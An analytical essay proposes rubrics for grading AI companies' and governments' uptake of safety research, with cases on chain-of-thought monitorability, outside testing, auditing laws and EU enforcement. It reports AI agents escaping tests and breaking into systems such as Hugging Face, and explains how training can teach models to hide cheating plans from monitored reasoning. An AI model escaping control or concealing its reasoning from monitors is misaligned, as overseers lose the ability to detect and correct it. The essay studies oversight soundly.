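The Adoption Impact Ladder grades organisations. Its highest level is routinization, when a practice has become part of an organisation's normal work. Routinization differs from the routine level in Hall's scale. A teacher who has used a curriculum comfortably for years is at Hall's routine level, but if the school drops the curriculum when she retires, the school never routinized it.

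Routinization also differs from implementation. In the earlier example of the study on falls, a town can implement a recommendation by re-laying one stretch of pavement, which is a one-time job. A yearly inspection for raised slabs is a practice the town could routinize. Good signs of routinization would be that the inspections continue after the official who proposed them has left and any special funding has run out.

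The levels just below routinization cover money and staff, so they can distinguish a council that has only approved a repair from one that has also paid for it. On the Knott and Wildavsky ladder, both councils remain at adoption until the work starts.

Romero-Lopez-Alberca, Alonso-Trujillo and colleagues (2021), in *A Semiautomated Classification System for Producing Service Directories*, used the scale to grade how far the regional government of Andalusia, Spain, had adopted their own software. The managers of 68 services in and around Seville had tested the software, which classifies health and social services so that planners can compare them. Three experts put its adoption at level 5 because the government had committed money and resources to testing it but did not yet use it routinely.

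All three experts also co-wrote the paper, so this was not an independent assessment. The Andalusian grade is also debatable, because the reasons given for it mention both allocation of funding and provision of resources. *Patterns of mental healthcare provision in rural areas*, which uses the scale for four other cases, describes the first as level 4 and the second as level 5. Clearer definitions would help. *A protocol using mixed methods for the impact analysis of the implementation*, a plan for evaluating a workplace mental health project, states that its definitions will be mutually exclusive. It also renames level 2 "incorporation".

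Romero-Lopez-Alberca and colleagues say an earlier Spanish study found good reliability for the scale, but they don't give a figure. The kappa of 0.33 they report measures how well the managers and an expert agreed on how to classify the services, not the reliability of the adoption grades.

Despite its name, the Adoption Impact Ladder stops before what Knott and Wildavsky call impact, because a government could use the software every day without anyone receiving better care.

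### Dates instead of opinions

Most of these measures depend on someone's opinion of how far use has progressed, but the Stages of Implementation Completion (SIC) relies on dated records of completed activities. Researchers developed it for a randomized trial of two ways to introduce a foster care programme for young people with serious behavioural problems. *Evaluation of two implementation strategies in 51 child county public service systems* explains that some counties in the trial worked alone, while others shared problems and advice with a group of their peers. The researchers needed a measure that would work for both.

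The original version divides eight stages into 31 activities, according to *Advancing the pragmatic measurement of sustainment*, a review of measures of whether programmes last. A later general version has 46 activities. *The relative value of Pre-Implementation stages for successful implementation of evidence-informed programs* mentions early-stage activities such as naming someone to champion the programme and meeting community partners.

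The team introducing the programme, or the researchers studying it, record when each activity is completed. *Testing the leadership and organizational change for implementation (LOCI) intervention*, the plan for a trial in addiction treatment, lists the three resulting scores: the number of days spent in each stage, the percentage of each stage's activities completed and the number of stages completed.

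Suppose two agencies have started offering the foster care programme. One took five months and completed every activity in the earlier stages, while the other took two years and skipped half the planning. On the Knott and Wildavsky ladder, both are at implementation. The SIC would show the second agency's slower pace and the activities it skipped, which might explain later problems.

The SIC also includes checks on fidelity, or how closely a practice matches what the research recommended. An agency can't reach the last stage just by offering something under the programme's name, because that stage requires it to deliver the programme competently.

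According to the review of sustainment measures, a Rasch analysis of the foster care version gave preliminary evidence of reliability and validity, but the review gives no coefficient. Dates can be wrong, but an outsider can check them against contracts, training records and minutes, whereas an official's claim that research influenced her is much harder to check.

The SIC works only if someone can list the necessary activities in advance. The developers of a foster care programme can do this because they know what a site must do to run the programme. Nobody could list such activities for the housing officials who slowly changed their minds about homelessness, or for a Dutch epidemiologist's report that recommended no particular action.

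## Grading an AI company's uptake of safety research

No published study appears to have applied the Knott and Wildavsky ladder to AI safety research, so the rubric below is new and untested. It adapts the ladder's seven stages to companies that develop AI models and, like the Stages of Implementation Completion, relies on dated records wherever they exist.

A questionnaire would be less useful for AI companies than it was for officials, because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models and their employees have to keep much of their work confidential. But the companies publish documents that an outsider can check. A system card describes a model's testing, risks and safeguards. A safety framework sets out a company's rules for evaluating its models for severe risks and responding to those risks.

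### A rubric for one piece of advice

| Stage | What has to be true | Evidence at a company | Can an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reception | The research reached staff who could act on it | Employees wrote part of it, or received a report or briefing | Authorship, yes; private briefings, rarely |
| 2. Cognition | Those staff read and understood it | A company document that summarises the research correctly | Only if the company publishes it |
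| 3. Reference | It changed how they think about a risk | Earlier and later documents that explain the risk differently; a citation in a system card is weaker evidence | Citations, yes; changes in thinking, seldom |
| 4. Effort | Somebody tried to get the advice followed | Staff or computing power assigned to it; a draft rule | Occasionally, and mostly as company-wide totals |
| 5. Adoption | Someone with authority decided to follow it | A written rule with a date and a scope | Yes, if the rule is public |
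| 6. Implementation | The company's practice matches the rule | Training logs, audit records or test results for each model | Published test results, yes; logs, no |
| 7. Impact | The risk is lower than it would have been without the research | A measured change in outcomes, with a comparison | Rarely, and the company may not know either |

An analyst should grade one piece of advice at a time, because a company may follow one recommendation in a paper and ignore the next. For each stage, the analyst records yes, no or unknown, with a date and a supporting document. The dates matter because companies can reverse a rule they have adopted, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it loosened its pledge to pause development.

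"Unknown" will be a common answer, and analysts shouldn't treat it as a pass or a fail. In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models. But according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026), the company had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after outsiders reported them. If an outsider finds no record of a lapse, there may have been none, or the company may not have disclosed it.

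The evidence outsiders can see is often too general. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, names ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as one influence on the company's approach. That would count as reference in the Laval surveys, which accept a citation, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done differently without the standard.

Evidence of effort has the same weakness. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that between under 1 per cent and under 5 per cent of staff work on safety at five large companies. These figures cover all safety work, so they can't show whether anyone is working on a particular recommendation.

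*OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a report by the Russian news outlet Profile, gives a more specific figure. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its most capable models takes extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what those models use. This is good evidence of effort because it is expensive. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring after its AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and the break-in may have influenced that decision more than any research paper did.

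### Advice about visible reasoning

Many recent AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other AI models can read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that such monitoring is useful to developers but fragile.

It is fragile partly because of how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader scores only the final answer, training gives the model little incentive to omit a plan to cheat from its reasoning, but if the grader also penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan down.

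Korbak and colleagues warned that training models on judgements of their visible reasoning might make that reasoning a less faithful guide to how the models reach their decisions. They also thought it might make models reason more safely, and they asked for more research on the trade-off rather than telling developers never to train this way. In one of their examples, a developer reasonably accepts a small loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour) in return for a dramatic improvement in the model's alignment.

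They recommended that developers build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider those results when deciding whether to train or release a model. The table below grades how far OpenAI had taken up the recommendation to publish and the warning about graders as of early December 2026.

| Stage | Publish monitorability results | Keep reasoning away from automated graders |
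|---|---|---|
| Reception and cognition | Yes: OpenAI employees co-wrote the paper (July 2025) | Yes, for the same reason |
| Reference | Unknown: they may already have held this view | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Effort | Yes: OpenAI built a set of tests | Yes: OpenAI drafted guidelines (September 2026) |
| Adoption | Probably: OpenAI tests monitorability before deployment (November 2026) | Partly: OpenAI calls the guidelines "initial" |
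| Implementation | Yes, for at least four models | Unknown |
| Impact | Unknown | Unknown |

The first two stages reveal little about OpenAI, because six of the paper's authors worked there. The two lead authors were at the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research when they wrote it, and both later worked at OpenAI. Evidence of reception would be more informative at a company with no authors on the paper, such as DeepSeek.

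OpenAI has the strongest record on publishing results. Its paper *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* described a set of tests and their results. OpenAI later added results to the public system cards of GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5 Thinking and o3, and released data and code so that other developers could report the same measures. Publishing results for four models doesn't commit OpenAI to doing so for the next one, so this is implementation but not yet routinization.

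It is harder to tell whether the results affect decisions. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. This shows that safety concerns can delay a release, but not that a monitorability score played any part. Better evidence would be a dated record of a poor score followed by a change of plan, such as returning to an earlier version of the model, an option Korbak and colleagues suggested.

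#### What OpenAI's guidelines establish

OpenAI addressed the warning about graders in September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports a guideline that automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not later use of a model inside or outside the company.

The word "should" makes this weaker evidence than a statement that OpenAI's graders never see the reasoning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, presents the guidelines as initial best practices that OpenAI expects to change, and says the company is still working on a framework to codify them. An analyst could reasonably place them at effort or at adoption, depending on whether a published guideline counts as a decision. They are not evidence of implementation, for which an outsider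 would need training records or a report from someone who had inspected them.

It is also hard to credit the 2025 paper for the guideline. Korbak and colleagues wrote that developers did not directly supervise the reasoning of reasoning models during reinforcement learning. If OpenAI already trained its models this way, Korbak and colleagues were asking it to continue an existing practice. Research can be useful by stopping a company from making a bad change, but the ladder handles this poorly because nothing visible happens. The best evidence would be a record that someone at OpenAI proposed showing the reasoning to graders and that colleagues rejected the idea because of the research.

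#### A lapse at Anthropic

The record at Anthropic is clearer because of errors in its training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses how these errors exposed a model's reasoning to the reward signal. This happened in about 8 per cent of training episodes for the model Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, counts it as at least the second independent incident of this kind at Anthropic.

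Since these were accidents, Anthropic evidently meant to keep the reasoning out of that signal, so it had adopted the practice in some form but not fully implemented it. A yes-or-no grade for implementation would have to be "no", even though the company apparently did as it intended in about 92 per cent of episodes.

That percentage is not a good measure of fidelity either, because a model might learn from a small share of its training to keep certain thoughts out of its reasoning, and it would carry that habit into everything it did afterwards. Redwood thinks the error significantly reduces confidence that the model's reasoning shows its intentions. Korbak and colleagues had listed how much of this kind of training pressure monitorability can withstand as an open question, so nobody can say how much of the benefit Anthropic lost.

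The lapse also makes Anthropic look worse than OpenAI, whose implementation grade is "unknown". That comparison is unfair because a company that checks its training records and admits a mistake gives analysts more to mark down than one that doesn't check.

#### Whether the advice worked

The intended impact is that developers can still catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI found in earlier tests that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not appear to reduce monitorability much. But its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

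The researchers used two stand-ins for monitorability, both of which they call imperfect: how well a model can solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how well it can control its written reasoning. Models that had become better at predicting text in their initial training were better at reasoning without writing it out. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could make a model better at controlling its written reasoning.

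These findings rule out a simple before-and-after comparison, because even if OpenAI follows the advice, monitorability might still fall, only by less than it would have otherwise. A fairer test would train two copies of a small model identically, except that the grader would see the reasoning of only one. The result might not hold for the largest models.

The advice may also change. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, proposed an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. Their method doesn't use a monitor's verdict, so it avoids teaching a model to fool one. A company that banned all training on reasoning couldn't use this method, though the 2025 paper did not rule it out. If the method holds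 up, an analyst who still grades companies against the ban will reward them for ignoring newer research.

### Outside testing before release

A company can follow the general advice to let outsiders test its models, and it can act on what the testers find. These two kinds of uptake need separate grades, because a company could invite testers for every model and ignore all their reports.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected details of outside testing from company documents and a survey for an edition of its scorecard that covered models from 2025. The table shows the five companies for which it found such details. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

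| Company and model | Outside testers | Longest continuous access before release | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named groups | Between two and three weeks | By testers, after company review |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Not given | By testers, after company review |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed organisations | Between three and five weeks | Google's own experts wrote the reports |
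| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | More than five weeks | By testers, after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government research academy | Not given | By testers, without company approval, after release |

If their accounts are accurate, all five companies reached implementation on the general advice, at least for these models. But a yes-or-no grade would hide important details about the testing. OpenAI's nine groups included METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and government institutes in Britain and the United States, but also a team from Microsoft, one of OpenAI's investors. xAI gave testers the longest access but didn't name them, so nobody outside the company can judge whether they were qualified or independent. The European Union's code of practice also asks companies that sign it to arrange outside evaluations, so some of this testing may be imposed use.

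#### Whether the results changed a decision

These records show who tested the models but not whether the results changed a decision. The outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished after OpenAI had deployed the model broadly among its own employees, so the final results can't have affected the decision to deploy it internally, though they could have affected the public release. At xAI and Z.ai, the tests finished before broad internal deployment, so the results could have affected both decisions.

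xAI also reported that it released the same version of Grok 4 that went through the final round of safety tests. This makes the results more relevant to the public, since the testers examined the model that people went on to use. It also means that xAI didn't alter the model in response to the final round. The testers may have found nothing serious, or xAI may have released the model despite their findings, and the record is the same in both cases.

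The best-documented example of a company acting on outside findings concerns a safeguard rather than a model release. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards.

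This is strong evidence of reception, and of adoption if OpenAI's account is accurate. Nobody outside the company has confirmed its claim of implementation, because METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. They could verify them by repeating their tests, which would also give some evidence of impact. Even then, the researchers might not deserve all the credit, because OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system while they were there.

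The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the opposite case. OpenAI clearly changed a release decision, but its explanation refers to its own safety standards and doesn't credit an outside tester. An analyst should therefore grade the outside findings as "unknown" at the adoption stage.

#### What the newer agreements could reveal

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, who will examine how it trains its models and uses them internally. Apollo Research will have a team of six working within OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second engagement of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to information on how test results inform release decisions, which is missing from the earlier records.

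In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. He points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. On the rubric, such a check would provide evidence of implementation, the kind of evidence outsiders most often lack.

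Limits on publication can also distort the grades, because a reader who doesn't know that something is missing from a report may think it found no serious problems when it did. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not the removal of a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. METR and Redwood had less freedom in their summer review, since they agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed from it.

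AI companies and evaluators have argued over publication terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before had decided their own conclusions and what to publish. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. An analyst should therefore record the publication terms next to each grade.

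### What company scorecards measure instead

Two existing scorecards grade what companies do or promise, but they don't replace the rubric because they aren't designed to trace those actions or promises to particular research.

The broader one is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, from safety frameworks to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Cs. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

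The indicators correspond to several stages of the ladder. Those on safety frameworks mostly concern adoption, those on outside testing concern implementation, and the benchmark results come closest to impact. But none of them covers why a company adopted a practice. One company might allow outside testing because its staff found the research convincing, and another because a customer insisted, and both could earn the same grade. The indicator on technical safety research tracks whether companies publish such work, but a company could publish fifty papers without using any of them.

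A company could also do well on the rubric and badly on the index. OpenAI has published monitorability results, as Korbak and colleagues recommended, but it earned a D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers preparation for extreme risks. The experts questioned the whole approach of monitoring a model's reasoning, arguing that "detection is not prevention". Both grades can be right, because a company can follow advice even if the advice isn't enough to make its models safe.

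Like the rubric, the index depends on what companies disclose. The institute can't verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice. For example, xAI fell from a D to an F in the same edition for which it didn't return the institute's survey, so some of that drop could reflect missing information.

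The other scorecard focuses on written commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 per cent.

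This scorecard is the more useful of the two for the adoption stage, because Stelling and colleagues give quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. An analyst can see whether a company has promised to do something or said only that it "may consider" doing it, a phrase the team found in many frameworks. If the team repeated the exercise, the dates of any changes would help show which research could have influenced them. An analyst can't use the scores to grade implementation, though, because the team examined commitments and warned that practice may differ.

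The scorecards help an analyst find a practice and its approximate date, but she still has to look for evidence that research contributed to it. A high score is not evidence that a company took up the risk-management research behind the criteria, because its staff may have reached the same practice independently or copied it from a competitor.

One of the index's recommendations shows how easily that last step can go wrong. In July 2026, the institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before deploying a model broadly inside the company. By November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment. OpenAI linked its stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face break-in, which also happened in July, so the timing alone doesn't show that it followed the institute's advice. An analyst can record that the practice changed, but would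 need a statement or an internal document from OpenAI before giving the index any credit.

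## Grading a government agency's uptake of safety research

An analyst grading a government's uptake of safety research has to name the body being graded, because one body usually writes a rule, another enforces it, and the staff who best understand the research may work for a third. An AI company, by contrast, can adopt a safety rule and carry it out itself. If experts at a British government institute have studied a paper but Parliament has never discussed it, there is no single answer to whether Britain has taken it up.

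The rubric below adapts the company version and is just as untested.

| Stage | What has to be true in government | Best evidence | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reception | The research reached someone who works on the issue | Written submissions, briefing records | Technical institute, committee staff |
| 2. Cognition | That person understood it | A staff analysis that summarises it correctly | Technical institute, committee staff |
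| 3. Reference | It changed how the body sees the problem | Earlier and later papers that explain the risk differently | Whoever drafts policy |
| 4. Effort | Somebody tried to turn the advice into policy | A bill, an amendment, draft guidance | Individual legislators, policy staff |
| 5. Adoption | A body with authority put the advice in a law, official guidance or a procurement rule | The final text, with its date, scope and start date | Legislature, regulator, purchasing department |
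| 6. Implementation | Staff, money and enforcement back the text | Filled posts, budgets, inspections, penalties | Regulator |
| 7. Impact | The risk is lower than it would have been without the research | A change in incidents or company behaviour, with a comparison | Often nobody knows |

An agency can adopt a safety practice through its purchasing rules, without a law. For example, a health ministry has adopted auditing if it decides to buy AI models only from companies that have passed an outside audit.

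Most of these rules apply to companies, so implementation includes both the regulator's enforcement and the companies' compliance. Either can happen without the other, as when a regulator hires inspectors but companies ignore the rule. The rubric is for grading the regulator, so an analyst should record the companies' compliance separately.

Before a law takes effect, the right grade for implementation is "not yet due" rather than "no". Some laws are repealed before they take effect. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, to take effect on 30 June 2026, but according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the state repealed and replaced it in May. Colorado had reached the adoption stage and then reversed it, without ever implementing the law.

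### The case for auditors

Independent auditing of AI companies is a good test case because researchers published a detailed proposal in January 2026 and governments acted on the same subject within months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that outside experts verify the safety and security claims of companies that build the most capable models. The auditors would also judge the companies' systems and practices against relevant standards, using confidential information.

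They described four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommended it as a baseline for all developers of such models. They set the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The third and fourth aren't feasible yet. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

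The paper's summary ends with eight next steps, six of which involve governments. Four of these are policy changes: setting up a body to oversee auditors, protecting good-faith auditing from legal action, clarifying insurance cover for AI risks, and requiring audits in public procurement. The other two are for governments to help fund research on auditing methods and to take part in early trials of the most demanding audits. The remaining steps are an accreditation programme for auditors and funding for independent checks on audit quality. None of the eight is a law requiring annual audits, so a legislature could agree with the paper's main idea without taking any of them.

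### What Illinois adopted

Illinois did roughly that when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The table compares the paper with the law's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | Brundage and colleagues | Illinois law |
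|---|---|---|
| Risks | Misuse, unintended behaviour, security, and social harms such as addiction to AI | Catastrophic risks |
| Access | Confidential information, including model internals and staff interviews | All materials "reasonably necessary" |
| Timing | Periodic audits, reviews after major changes, continuous monitoring | Once a year |
| Independence | Disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods, a search for other ways to pay auditors | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; the company pays, but not according to the result |
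| Quality of auditors | Accreditation and an oversight body | "Demonstrated competence", with no accrediting body |
| Confidence in the result | Four levels | No levels |

The audit covers compliance with the section of the law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The auditors described in the paper would also compare the company with the industry's best practice.

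Grading from the legal text avoids errors in news coverage. For example, CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* (2026) gives the threshold for catastrophic property damage as $1 million, but the law sets it at $1 billion.

### Whether Illinois used the paper

As with company practices, a law can match a paper even if its drafters never used the paper. Citations, testimony and drafting records can help show whether they did.

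The law's provisions on AI cite no research, but at least one supporter of the law did. Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* describes testimony from Scott Wisor, policy director of the nonprofit Secure AI Project. He told legislators that three leading companies had reported, in their own safety evaluations, that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. On the rubric, his testimony is evidence of reception for the companies' evaluations, not for the auditing paper.

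Opponents didn't cite the paper either, although parts of it would have helped them. NetChoice, a trade association, objected in its testimony of 26 May, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), that nobody had set standards for these audits or certified anyone to carry them out. CCIA, another trade association, made the same objection on 5 June in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). CCIA preferred Virginia's approach of first studying whether independent verification is feasible, which could be a way to prepare for audits or to delay them. Brundage's team had also seen a need for standards and accreditation, but took it as a reason to build them quickly.

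The two sides also disagreed about whether auditors exist. In Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026), an industry representative says no American company is accredited to audit these models, and Wisor's organisation replies that there are ways to audit them. Both can be right, since a group may be able to audit models before anyone accredits it.

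The one link to the paper is weak. *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports Wisor's view that the research organisations METR, Transluce and AVERI could do some of the audits. All three had staff among the paper's 48 authors, and Brundage works at AVERI. This shows that a prominent supporter knew of the authors' organisations, but not that any legislator had received the paper.

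The drafting record suggests another source for the audit requirement. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), the bill followed similar laws in California and New York. New York's RAISE Act, which went through the legislature in 2025, at first had a similar audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy industry lobbying, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). If so, the idea was in a state bill before the paper came out. The Illinois bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, had a separate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, that also provided for outside audits of large developers.

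BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* lists the bill as introduced in January 2025, a year before the paper, but that doesn't rule out the paper's influence, because legislators can replace a bill's entire text and keep its number. An analyst would need to find the first draft that contains an audit clause. If that draft is older than the paper, the paper can't have inspired the clause, though it could still have influenced details such as the rule on auditors' fees. For now, New York's bill seems the more likely source, and the grade for reference should be "unknown".

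### A register in California and a pledge in Washington

California's AB 1405, which concerns a register of AI auditors, is closest to the paper's advice on accreditation, but a register can list auditors without testing their competence. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* lists AI auditing among the subjects of bills that reached Governor Gavin Newsom. He had until 30 September 2026 to sign or veto them, and any he neither signed nor vetoed would become law. Adoption should stay at "unknown" until an analyst has confirmed the outcome for AB 1405. A search for "AI audit" could mislead because Newsom signed SB 1119, a separate bill that requires child safety audits of chatbot operators.

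The White House accord of September 2026 is harder to place on the scale. The leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, voluntarily pledged to set up internal oversight teams, use independent external auditors and have a board committee oversee the reports. CBS News notes that the pledge isn't binding. The accord is similar to official guidance, so it earns partial credit for adoption. For the companies, it is a promise, and an analyst should look for signed contracts with auditors before grading them higher.

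| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body graded | General Assembly, then the state agency and attorney general | Legislature and governor | White House |
| Closest advice in the paper | Independent audits | Accreditation of auditors | Independent audits |
| Reception, cognition and reference | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Effort | Yes | Yes | Yes |
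| Adoption | Yes, July 2026 | Unknown | Partly, September 2026 |
| Implementation | Not yet due | Unknown | Unknown |
| Impact | Not yet due | Unknown | Unknown |

The grades from effort down record that governments acted on the same idea as the paper. They don't credit the paper with causing it.

Illinois has at least provided for implementation. Large developers will share the cost of running the law through fees, and the attorney general can sue a company that doesn't hire an auditor. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first penalty would always be less than 0.2 per cent of revenue. The state's emergency management agency must publish its first report, with combined data on safety incidents, by 1 January 2029. The data might eventually help to show impact.

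The grades could still change. On 30 November, Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* (2026) still listed the law among those taking effect in January. But Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill from June would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that "specifically regulate the development" of AI models. If Congress passed it, and courts read it to cover the Illinois law, the audits might never begin. The Illinois law lets companies comply with a federal law instead, but only if that law requires equivalent audits.

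### What the European Commission has done with its powers

By contrast, the AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI Act for general-purpose models, has begun to use its powers. The Act requires companies to have outside experts test their very capable models. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, so the 2026 paper can't have influenced that requirement.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

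The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

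On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

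An analyst who relied on headlines might grade this too high. A request for information is a preliminary step, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the EU as "investigating" the two companies. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. In November, Virkkunen told reporters only that investigations were possible, and by early December no model evaluation, restriction or fine under these powers had been reported. The Commission questioned app stores on 2 December about apps that make fake nude images, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

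The fairest grade for the AI Office is partial implementation, because it has staff and has begun to enforce the rules but hasn't used its strongest powers. Not using them isn't necessarily a failure, since four months is a short time and companies may comply because those powers exist.

The AI Office could also lose its authority over the incidents it is asking about if a court reads the Act more narrowly than the Commission does. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

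The EU has a formal route for research to reach the regulator through a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Its members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the auditing paper. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel met on 23 November. This is good evidence of reception by the panel, but not by the office's own staff.

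Punto Informatico says that, on the panel's advice, the AI Office asked companies about safety and outside evaluation. That would be evidence of the panel's influence, but the office had already asked about the same subjects in August, before the 9 October panel meeting that the article describes. The claim holds only if the panel gave its advice before the August request or the office sent another request after the meeting.

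### Six questions for officials who work on AI

Public records rarely show what officials read or thought, so a survey could help with the lower stages. The questions below are an untested draft, adapted from the six items that Landry's group used for Canadian officials in 2003. Officials would answer each question about one named paper with "yes", "no", "don't know" or "not part of my job", and give dates where they can.

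| 2003 stage | Draft question | Rewording needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reception | Did this paper, or a briefing on it, reach you? | Slight: much AI research arrives as online drafts, blog posts or company reports, which officials may not think of as research |
| Cognition | Which of these four statements is the paper's main recommendation? | Major: people may believe they understood a paper when they didn't |
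| Discussion | Did you discuss it at a meeting, and who else was there? | Slight: it helps to know whether AI companies or the paper's authors took part |
| Reference | (a) Did you cite it in a document? (b) Did it change your view of the risk, and how? | Major: citing a paper and learning from it are different things |
| Adoption | Did you propose a rule, an amendment, guidance or spending because of it? | Major: the 2003 item measured personal effort, so the stage should be called effort |
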